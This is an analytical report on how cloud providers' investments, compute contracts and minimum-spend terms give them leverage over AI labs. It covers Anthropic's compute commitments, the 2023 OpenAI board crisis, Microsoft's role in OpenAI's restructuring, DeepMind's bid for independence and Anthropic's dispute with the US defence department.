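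| Provider | September draft | Filing of 26 October | Amendment of 2 November | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $17bn |
| Amazon | $110bn | $110bn | $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11bn |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | About $7bn |

Microsoft's end date is from the September draft and may have changed when the amount rose. The three averages add up to about $35 billion a year. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, and the minimums would take roughly half.

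Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ much more, mainly because they count different things:

- Reuters' $518 billion covered six partners in the September draft. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of it, or had to pay regardless of use.
- MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains, added potential spending to firm commitments.
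- Anthropic's own total on 2 November was $895.4 billion, including leases. About $213.8 billion of this depended on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that someone could end early.
- On 10 November the total rose to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

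Anthropic's own totals exclude the further $125 billion to $150 billion it expects to pay for computing on Google-designed chips. That probably explains why The Information reported in May that Anthropic would spend about $200 billion with Google, far more than the minimum in the filing.

### Paying for computing it does not use

If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference under what NDTV Profit calls a "true-up" provision. For example, if it had spent $95 billion by then, it would owe Amazon another $15 billion and get no computing for that money. Anthropic's contract with Google has a similar term.

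This makes it harder for other providers to win Anthropic's business. Suppose Anthropic expects to fall $15 billion short of its spending commitment to Amazon, and Microsoft offers to do $10 billion of Amazon's work for $7 billion. If Anthropic moved the work, it would still owe Amazon the $10 billion and would also have to pay Microsoft $7 billion. Anthropic would therefore stay with Amazon even though Microsoft was 30% cheaper.

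For now, Anthropic has too little computing. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract, it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term deals that cost much more than its long-term ones. The minimum will start to matter if demand for Claude falls or if Anthropic wants to leave Amazon.

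Sean points out that the provider is paid only as it delivers computing capacity, so Amazon cannot collect $11 billion a year for data centres it has not built.

### Investment that arrives in stages

Amazon will pay Anthropic its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion portions tied to agreed levels of computing capacity, so the money arrives as Anthropic's computing bills rise. The arrangement also rewards Anthropic for growing at the pace Amazon wants.

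Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the units of capacity that Amazon's funding depends on and the revenue targets that Google's depends on. If that capacity is in Amazon's own data centres, a delay in building them could also delay Amazon's investment.

Under Broadcom's financing, if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate on the notes that cover its equipment rent rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article. On $10 billion of notes, annual interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion. Each $1 billion of debt would convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion.

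Google and the chipmaker AMD also tie some of their funding to leases or to their equipment coming into use. Such terms give a partner little leverage over a lab that is growing quickly, but they become expensive when the lab is short of revenue and has fewer alternatives.

### Scarce chips and discounts

A supplier has the most leverage when customers cannot buy the same thing elsewhere. In late 2023, some AI developers waited months to rent chips from the large cloud providers. One told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. In October 2024, Amazon still told investors that nearly everyone had less AI capacity than they needed. A partnership gave a lab earlier access to this scarce capacity.

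The partnerships also made computing cheaper for the labs. FTC staff found that some of the labs' discounts were much larger than certain discounts the cloud providers advertised. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI servers for customers who committed for three years. Staff did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so the labs' discounts may have been normal for buyers of their size.

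A lab that budgets around a large discount on computing has a lot to lose when its contract comes up for renewal. For example, a hypothetical lab that gets 60% off computing with a list price of $10 billion pays $4 billion. Cutting the discount to 50% would raise the bill to $5 billion, a 25% increase. The provider could make such a change without breaking any promise, and could attribute it to the shortage of chips.

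FTC staff were also concerned that a cloud provider with a stake in one lab might give that lab scarce chips and leave fewer for competing labs. Staff did not establish that any provider had done this deliberately.

There is one report of providers holding back computing from their own partner. FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports, based on a leaked draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor. If true, this would be the most direct evidence of providers using supply as leverage. But the claim is third-hand, and a general shortage would also explain the difficulty. Google and Microsoft agreed to sell Anthropic more that autumn, with Microsoft's minimum 43% higher in October than in the September draft. The report is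 therefore a reason to watch how the providers allocate their chips, but weak evidence that they are already withholding them from Anthropic.

### What it costs to switch

Leaving a cloud provider is difficult partly because of contracts. FTC staff thought that a lab might have to stay with a provider to receive future investments from it. They also suggested that labs might accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would, because the provider was offering money and scarce computing together. Cloud providers may also charge customers egress fees to move their data out, and labs store enormous amounts of data.

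The technical work of switching clouds is probably harder to avoid. When FTC staff wrote their study, leaving Amazon's or Google's cloud also meant giving up that company's chips and rewriting the software that ran directly on them. Amazon's Neuron software, for example, works only with Amazon's chips.

Anthropic can now use chips designed by Google without renting them all from Google's cloud. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

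Anthropic has also written software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This makes it much easier for Anthropic to move work between its current suppliers, but it doesn't create spare chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if Amazon cut its supply next month, Anthropic would have to rent expensive short-term computing, serve fewer customers or delay training. With 18 months' notice, it could probably replace much of what it lost.

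### Customers who buy through a partner

Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The figure was 48% for the first half of 2026, when Microsoft was selling Claude too. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, so its sales through partners grew about as fast as its direct sales.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales through the clouds in 2025:

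$351 million ÷ $2,160 million = 0.1625, or about 16 cents per dollar

If a bank spent $100 on Claude through Amazon, Amazon would keep about $16 and pass $84 to Anthropic. Anthropic would then pay for the computing that answered the bank's requests. Such computing cost Anthropic about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or $15 in this example. If the work ran in Amazon's data centres, Amazon would receive about $31 of the bank's $100.

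The relationship with the customer matters more than the fees. The bank already has a contract with Amazon and has approved it as a supplier. To buy from Anthropic directly, it would have to negotiate a new contract and probably do another security review. The Next Web reports that Amazon's customers can now also use the full Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers, through their Amazon accounts. This brings Anthropic more buyers, but Amazon bills customers who might otherwise have signed up with Anthropic.

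Amazon is still unlikely to threaten to remove Claude from its catalogue, because customers who had built software on Claude could buy it from Google or Microsoft instead, and might move other business there too. A provider has more to gain from small changes that few customers would leave over, such as charging a higher fee or listing the model less prominently.

### What limits the partners' leverage

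Anthropic's three large cloud partners account for only 31% of the $895.4 billion of commitments it disclosed on 2 November. It has also agreed to buy computing from SpaceXAI and from two smaller providers, Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide the land, power and data-centre staff, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The programme's stated purpose is to make Anthropic less dependent on suppliers that compete with it.

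Several suppliers can depend on the same chip designer, so this variety is a little misleading. Broadcom makes Google's chips, and its $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Anthropic appear to be largely for those chips. If so, the leases and Google's own contract would together make nearly a third of the commitments dependent on Google's designs.

Anthropic has more cash since its listing, so a partner such as Amazon could do it less harm by delaying or withholding investment. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Based on the final share numbers it published, Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion in the public offering, before fees, and about $26 billion in the private sale. The total is roughly $250 billion, and a $5 billion portion of Amazon's investment is about 2% of that.

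But cash does not remove the dependence on supply. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its compute commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its reserves would cover a little over half of this, and it would need revenue or new funding for the rest. Lenders see some risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi.

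The long contracts protect Anthropic as well as binding it. Anthropic can cancel its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the provider commits a serious breach, and the providers presumably have to supply the agreed capacity for the same period. The first SpaceX agreement, worth $1.25 billion a month, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could stop paying if demand fell, but it also risks SpaceX taking the chips back while it is training a model on them.

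Anthropic still warned in its September draft that its computing might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers. A contract cannot prevent every delay, and it does not cover the extra capacity a growing lab will want next year. Partners probably have more influence over that capacity than over what they have already promised.

Corporate partners also have a lot to lose. In spring 2026, Google had about $460 billion of unfilled cloud orders, and Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Based on the minimum in Anthropic's filing, the share would be about 26%, still a lot for one customer. Google's chips may also be hard to rent to anyone else. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considered re-leasing them riskier than re-leasing Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

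Google was anxious to keep Anthropic as a customer even when Anthropic was small. In September 2023, a group of Nvidia chips that Anthropic rented from Google kept failing. Google's managers had engineers work seven days a week for a month to fix the problem, according to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Business Finds Itself at a Crossroads*. A senior engineer told more than 50 colleagues that the cost of failure was "too large" for both Google and Anthropic. Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic a week after the work began.

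Cloud providers have the advantage over labs when chips are scarce. A lab that loses computing has to turn customers away within days, while a provider that loses a lab can rent many of the chips to someone else. In a glut, the lab would normally gain the advantage because providers would compete for its business, but Anthropic's minimum commitments would stop it from using much of that advantage. The length of the contracts therefore matters more than their size. Amazon's runs until 2036, and nobody can know how scarce chips will be by then.

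### How OpenAI's position compares

OpenAI has also spread its future spending among suppliers. It promised Microsoft a further $250 billion in October 2025, agreed to a $300 billion contract with Oracle and added $100 billion to its commitment to Amazon. Oracle accounts for 46% of these three sums combined, while Anthropic's largest supplier, Broadcom, accounts for about 18% of Anthropic's total. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, Oracle does not develop leading AI models, so it has little reason to hold OpenAI back.

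OpenAI can now choose other suppliers of computing, but their data centres take time to build, and Microsoft keeps much of its practical leverage until they open. The Decoder reported in May that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it with Microsoft.

OpenAI also seems to need investors' money more than Anthropic does. Its expected server spending for the year exceeds its expected revenue of $36 billion, while Anthropic spent a little over half of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. A delayed payment from an investor could cause OpenAI more difficulty than it would cause Anthropic, unless OpenAI had similar reserves.

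Suppliers are exposed to OpenAI too. By May, Oracle's shares had fallen 45% from their level the previous September, when it announced the OpenAI contract. Oracle has no comparable deal with Anthropic to fall back on, but Amazon and Microsoft supply both labs. If Anthropic used fewer of Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon could offer the spare ones to OpenAI, which has already agreed to take a large number. By becoming less dependent on any one cloud provider, the labs have also made Amazon and Microsoft less dependent on either of them.

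## What partners did when a lab's direction was in dispute

A partner has influenced a lab if the lab did something it would not otherwise have done. Showing this takes four pieces of information:

- what the partner wanted
- what the lab would have done without the partner
- which right or lever the partner used
- what happened

Outsiders can often find out what happened, but rarely what the lab would have done without the partner's influence. Labs frequently do what a partner wants for reasons of their own.

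In August 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for a huge amount of computing power to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft decided it would cost too much. OpenAI rented the computing power from Google instead, so Microsoft's refusal did not change OpenAI's research. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the emails about this request among more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

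Microsoft seems to have had more effect in 2022. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI to reach this figure before Microsoft invested up to $10 billion more. OpenAI then expanded its sales team, though it might have done some of this anyway. Altman may also have found it convenient to attribute his own target to Microsoft. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a partner's money pushed a lab towards selling products.

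### The November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. They relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The timeline below uses Pacific time and comes mostly from GeekWire.

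| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November, evening | The directors tell Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 November, just before noon | Murati warns Nadella and Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears |
| Friday, noon | The directors dismiss Altman and announce it at once; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, loses his board seat and resigns hours later |
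| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman's team |
| Sunday 19 November | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaces Murati; Nadella announces that Microsoft is ready to hire Altman and key colleagues |
| Monday 20 November | Hundreds of employees threaten to leave for Microsoft |
| Tuesday 21 November | Altman discusses possible directors with Microsoft's executives; that night OpenAI announces his return and a new board |

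Microsoft had no part in the dismissal. According to Lopatto's courtroom report for The Verge, Toner testified that the directors had not asked Microsoft or any other investor or customer for their views.

Microsoft could accept either Altman's return to OpenAI or his move to Microsoft with his colleagues. McCauley said in a deposition that Nadella wanted the old leadership back, while Nadella denied having demanded it, according to People Matters. Nadella testified that he made the job offer to stop the team from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

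The directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that this was worth considering among difficult options. No one can know whether Anthropic would have agreed to terms acceptable to the directors, but the directors had at least one alternative to reinstating Altman.

### How much Microsoft contributed to Altman's return

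Microsoft's main source of influence was its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Employees who resign in protest normally give up any shares they have not yet earned, which at OpenAI could be worth a lot. Microsoft estimated that hiring the staff and matching their pay and unearned shares would cost about $25 billion. The offer let employees threaten to leave with little financial risk.

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors by making the threat of a mass departure much more credible and giving Altman more power to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she might prefer to blame outside pressure for the failure of that decision. But her explanation agrees with Sutskever's. He voted to bring Altman back, a vote he called "a Hail Mary", because he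 feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's researchers was unusually threatening because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used. An ordinary employer could have hired the researchers but would have had to start again without their models.

Microsoft did not cause the employees' anger, however. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave. Many of them could probably have found work at Google or at a new company led by Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes Altman's return to the employees' protests and does not mention Microsoft's offer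 as a cause.

Other investors also fought for Altman's return and considered suing the board (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). They had much less leverage than Microsoft. A lawsuit could have taken months, and the directors could have argued that their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors' profits. Venture capital firms also could not give several hundred researchers jobs and access to a supercomputer by the following week.

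The employees' threat to resign was probably the main reason the directors gave in, but Microsoft's offer led the directors to give in sooner and on worse terms. The offer would have achieved little if the employees had been content with Altman's dismissal, but without it the directors might have waited to see how many people really resigned.

GeekWire's account of the messages includes no threat by Microsoft to withhold computing power. Microsoft had little reason to make one, since the directors knew that Microsoft supplied it.

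### Choosing OpenAI's new directors

That Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft president Brad Smith about possible members of a new board. The court first released the text messages with most of the names blacked out. Musk's lawyers introduced a fuller version during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire published many of the names.

| Candidate | What Microsoft's executives said | Result |
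|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested Gordon, then Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called the choice too risky | Joined in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
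| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, former media executives | Smith recommended both | Did not join |

Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. Microsoft, as OpenAI's supplier, was therefore objecting to possible directors because they might favour other suppliers. But a director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business well could have helped OpenAI, particularly when it later wanted more computing than Microsoft could provide.

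GeekWire's description of the messages as "closer to a shadow veto" goes further than the results support. Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection, after Altman asked the others whether they could "live with it". Besides Gordon, the executives seriously suggested ten people, and only Desmond-Hellmann joined. It is also unclear whether Greene or Gordon would have become a director if Nadella had said nothing.

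Altman was not a director at the time and had to reach agreement with those who were. Bret Taylor, who became the new chair, testified that the outgoing board formally appointed its successors. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. A lawyer for Musk told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors, but it would be more accurate to say that he was consulted on them.

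Even so, the consultation gave Microsoft influence that was not in any contract. Altman wanted Microsoft, his largest investor, to be satisfied with a board before he accepted it, so an objection from Nadella could rule out a candidate before the directors considered that person.

Microsoft wanted directors with business experience. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. Toner and McCauley, who had worked on AI governance, left the board. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who now chairs its safety committee, so any loss of safety expertise on the board was not permanent.

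Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that OpenAI's enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft received only an observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

### What the trial decided about Microsoft

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, most of it before OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and that Microsoft had helped them do so.

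In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out Musk's claims against Microsoft for interfering with a contract and for unjust enrichment, but sent to trial his claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty by OpenAI's leaders. Microsoft could be liable only if it had actually known of the breach. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence on what Microsoft knew. In March 2018 Scott wrote that he could not imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 include the words "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI.

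The judge called this "considerable evidence", but at that stage she had to view it in the light most favourable to Musk, and she decided only that a jury should hear the claim. Scott later testified that he had written the 2018 email as a sceptic evaluating a deal and had been thinking of another donor, Reid Hoffman. Microsoft's trial lawyer, Russell Cohen, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the defence had presented Microsoft as a responsible partner that knew of no conditions on Musk's donations.

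Cohen relied most on Musk's September 2020 post that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Cohen argued that if Musk believed this in 2020, his 2024 lawsuit came too late. In making this argument, Microsoft defended itself with one of the strongest public claims about its influence over OpenAI.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, GeekWire reported. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

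The verdict therefore does not show that Microsoft lacked influence over OpenAI. The emails, texts and testimony are more useful evidence, though they are biased. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case, and Nadella testified while defending his company against a very large claim.

### Microsoft's price for OpenAI's restructuring

Microsoft's approval rights gave it much clearer influence over OpenAI's restructuring than it had over the board. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it received approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the structure of OpenAI's for-profit business, payments to investors, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting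 rights" on the board but that its approval rights covered the restructuring.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would replace the structure that limited investors' profits. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft could block the change by doing nothing, and each month of delay put the funding at greater risk.

Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation would give Microsoft a larger stake, because it was exchanging a limited claim on profits for shares. If that claim was worth $60 billion, for example, it would be 34% to 49% of OpenAI at Morgan Stanley's estimates and 17% at Goldman Sachs's.

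In September 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft would hold 32.5% of OpenAI, which fell to 27% after SoftBank invested. The deal closed on 28 October. OpenAI also extended Microsoft's rights to its technology and promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing. OpenAI used that freedom six days after the deal closed, when it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

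The end of the profit limits may prove to be Microsoft's largest gain. Under the earlier agreements, it could receive up to $92 billion: $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. The 2023 limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said that all investors and the nonprofit together had first claims of $275 billion, including about $6 billion for the nonprofit. Any profits beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

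The table compares the old and new terms for two hypothetical totals of profit paid out. It leaves out the annual increases, which would have moved some of the nonprofit's money to investors, and any later change in the stakes.

| Total paid out | Microsoft, old terms | Microsoft, with 27% | Nonprofit, old terms | Nonprofit, with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $275bn | $92bn | $74bn | $6bn | $72bn |
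| $2,000bn | $92bn | $540bn | $1,731bn | $520bn |

The nonprofit therefore does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and probably worse if it is enormously successful, while the reverse is true for Microsoft. Nadella suggested in court that Microsoft could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company instead of a public benefit corporation.

Besides Microsoft, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

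Under the conditions that OpenAI and the attorneys general agreed on that October, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. Taylor testified that Kolter, the chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI must also give notice of important changes to its governance.

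Microsoft had less effect than the attorneys general on who controls OpenAI, but more on who gets OpenAI's profits and technology. The trial added little to what was known about the attorneys general's role because the judge disallowed most questions about it.

### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

Microsoft had the right to refuse the restructuring, but its rights in a dispute over Amazon were less certain. On 27 February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business would also be the only outside cloud provider to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

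Microsoft believed that its contract required all access to OpenAI's models to go through Azure. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. "We know our contract," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, according to Techzine. A Microsoft spokesperson was more restrained, repeating the company's joint statement with OpenAI that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs (Carey, 2026, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*).

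The dispute centred on a system that OpenAI and Amazon called the Stateful Runtime Environment, TechSpot reported. An agent needs to remember what it has already done, so OpenAI could argue that the service was stateful and allowed to run on Amazon's cloud. But the agent also has to send a request to a model each time it decides what to do next. If those requests counted as stateless, Microsoft could argue that the core of the service still belonged on Azure. A judge might have needed a long time to decide who was right.

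Microsoft never sued, and the companies kept talking. On 27 April, two months after Amazon's announcement, they published the amended agreement that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. The next day, Amazon moved to offer OpenAI's models on its cloud. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent research firm's publication, described the amendment as seeming to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening.

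OpenAI would have sold Frontier through Amazon if Microsoft had not objected, and it eventually did so with Microsoft's agreement. This shows no lasting influence by Microsoft on the decision itself, but its contract did affect the terms. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for the end of the AGI clause, and it kept the right to offer new products first.

Microsoft's threat to sue probably helped bring about the amended agreement, because uncertainty about Frontier could have put off business customers. But the agreement also settled questions that had nothing to do with Amazon, and the companies may already have been negotiating those. The report of the threat came from an unnamed person who may have spoken to improve Microsoft's bargaining position. Microsoft had good reasons not to sue. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI and profited from its growth, and it would have been suing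 to stop a $50 billion investment in the company.

### Google and DeepMind

A company that owns a lab outright can refuse what the lab wants without buying off other shareholders or relying on a disputed contract. DeepMind's founders tried to limit that power before they sold the lab to Google in 2014. The two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology. If DeepMind built AGI, an ethics board would control it. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, wrote that the board's members were not publicly known, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

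The agreement resembled OpenAI's later AGI clause, since both were meant to let a technology company pay for research without owning its most powerful result. DeepMind was in a much weaker position to enforce its version because its managers worked for the company they would have had to sue, while OpenAI had its own board and could sue Microsoft.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* cited the Wall Street Journal's report of the decision and noted that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses.

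Google would instead review DeepMind's work through an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives. The Wall Street Journal's report did not cover what had happened to the board the founders had negotiated. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" as well as its parent company's full support.

The clearest case of influence here is DeepMind's failed bid for independence, which Google opposed and could block because it owned the lab. Google's main risk was that researchers would leave. DeepMind had no investor like SoftBank whose funding would force a decision by a certain date. But the dispute was about DeepMind's legal structure, so it does not show how often Google overruled the lab on research, where DeepMind may well have had the autonomy it described.

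In 2026 Google, which owns DeepMind, agreed to let the US defence department use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen, according to the essay. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent the agreement and then resigned.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

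Anthropic had refused similar terms when the defence department, with which it had a $200 million contract, demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude. The company did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department began removing Claude from its systems and told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

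Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell Claude and do business with the US government, so the decision put them in an awkward position. Their safest course would have been to press Anthropic to accept the department's terms, or to stop selling Claude until the dispute ended. Losing their sales would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the $200 million contract, since almost half of its revenue came through the three companies.

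Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the next day Microsoft, as an outside party, filed a brief supporting it. Microsoft argued that using such a designation in a contract dispute "may bring severe economic effects that are not in the public interest", Newsday reported. It also complained that the department had given contractors vague instructions, so it was defending its own interests as a contractor as well as Anthropic's.

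Amazon and Google, which had invested far more in Anthropic, were more cautious. They said Claude would remain available to their commercial customers, according to The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit Against Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'*. Briefly's *Tech industry rallies behind Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that trade groups whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also filed a brief against the Pentagon's designation. Filing through a trade group carries less political risk for a company than filing in its own name.

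More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a separate brief supporting Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them. They signed as individuals, so their brief is not evidence of Google's position.

Anthropic did not change its terms. In August a federal court in California set aside one of the department's two designations. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's reasons did not matter under that law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

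The dispute does not show that partners influenced Anthropic. Any private pressure from Amazon or Google to compromise failed. Private encouragement to hold firm may have made an expensive decision easier, but Anthropic had refused the department's demand before any of the three cloud companies made these public statements. By continuing to sell Claude, however, the cloud companies limited Anthropic's financial losses from the refusal.

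Google's interests were more mixed than Microsoft's. It owned a large part of Anthropic, but it could also sell its own models to a department that had stopped buying Claude, and it accepted terms that Anthropic would not. Google could therefore gain from a decision that harmed Anthropic, though this does not mean it wanted Anthropic to lose.

### Why silence about Anthropic is weak evidence

The FTC staff study does not identify any decision by Anthropic that Amazon or Google changed. It could hardly have done so, because staff concealed which company held which right. Labs and their partners also have reasons to keep such episodes private, since the lab wants to look independent and the partner wants to avoid attention from competition authorities.

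Microsoft's history with OpenAI shows how long a partner's influence can stay hidden. In November 2023, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat on OpenAI's board. Outsiders did not see the text messages about OpenAI's new directors until January 2026, and the names of Greene and Gordon came out that May. Both became public because Musk had the money and motive to pursue a lawsuit for almost two years. No comparable case has exposed the private messages between Anthropic's leaders and the leaders of Amazon or Google.

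A simple calculation shows how little to infer from silence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Amazon has changed an important decision at Anthropic, and that the public would have learned of it by now in one such case out of five. If nothing has come out, the probability falls only to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

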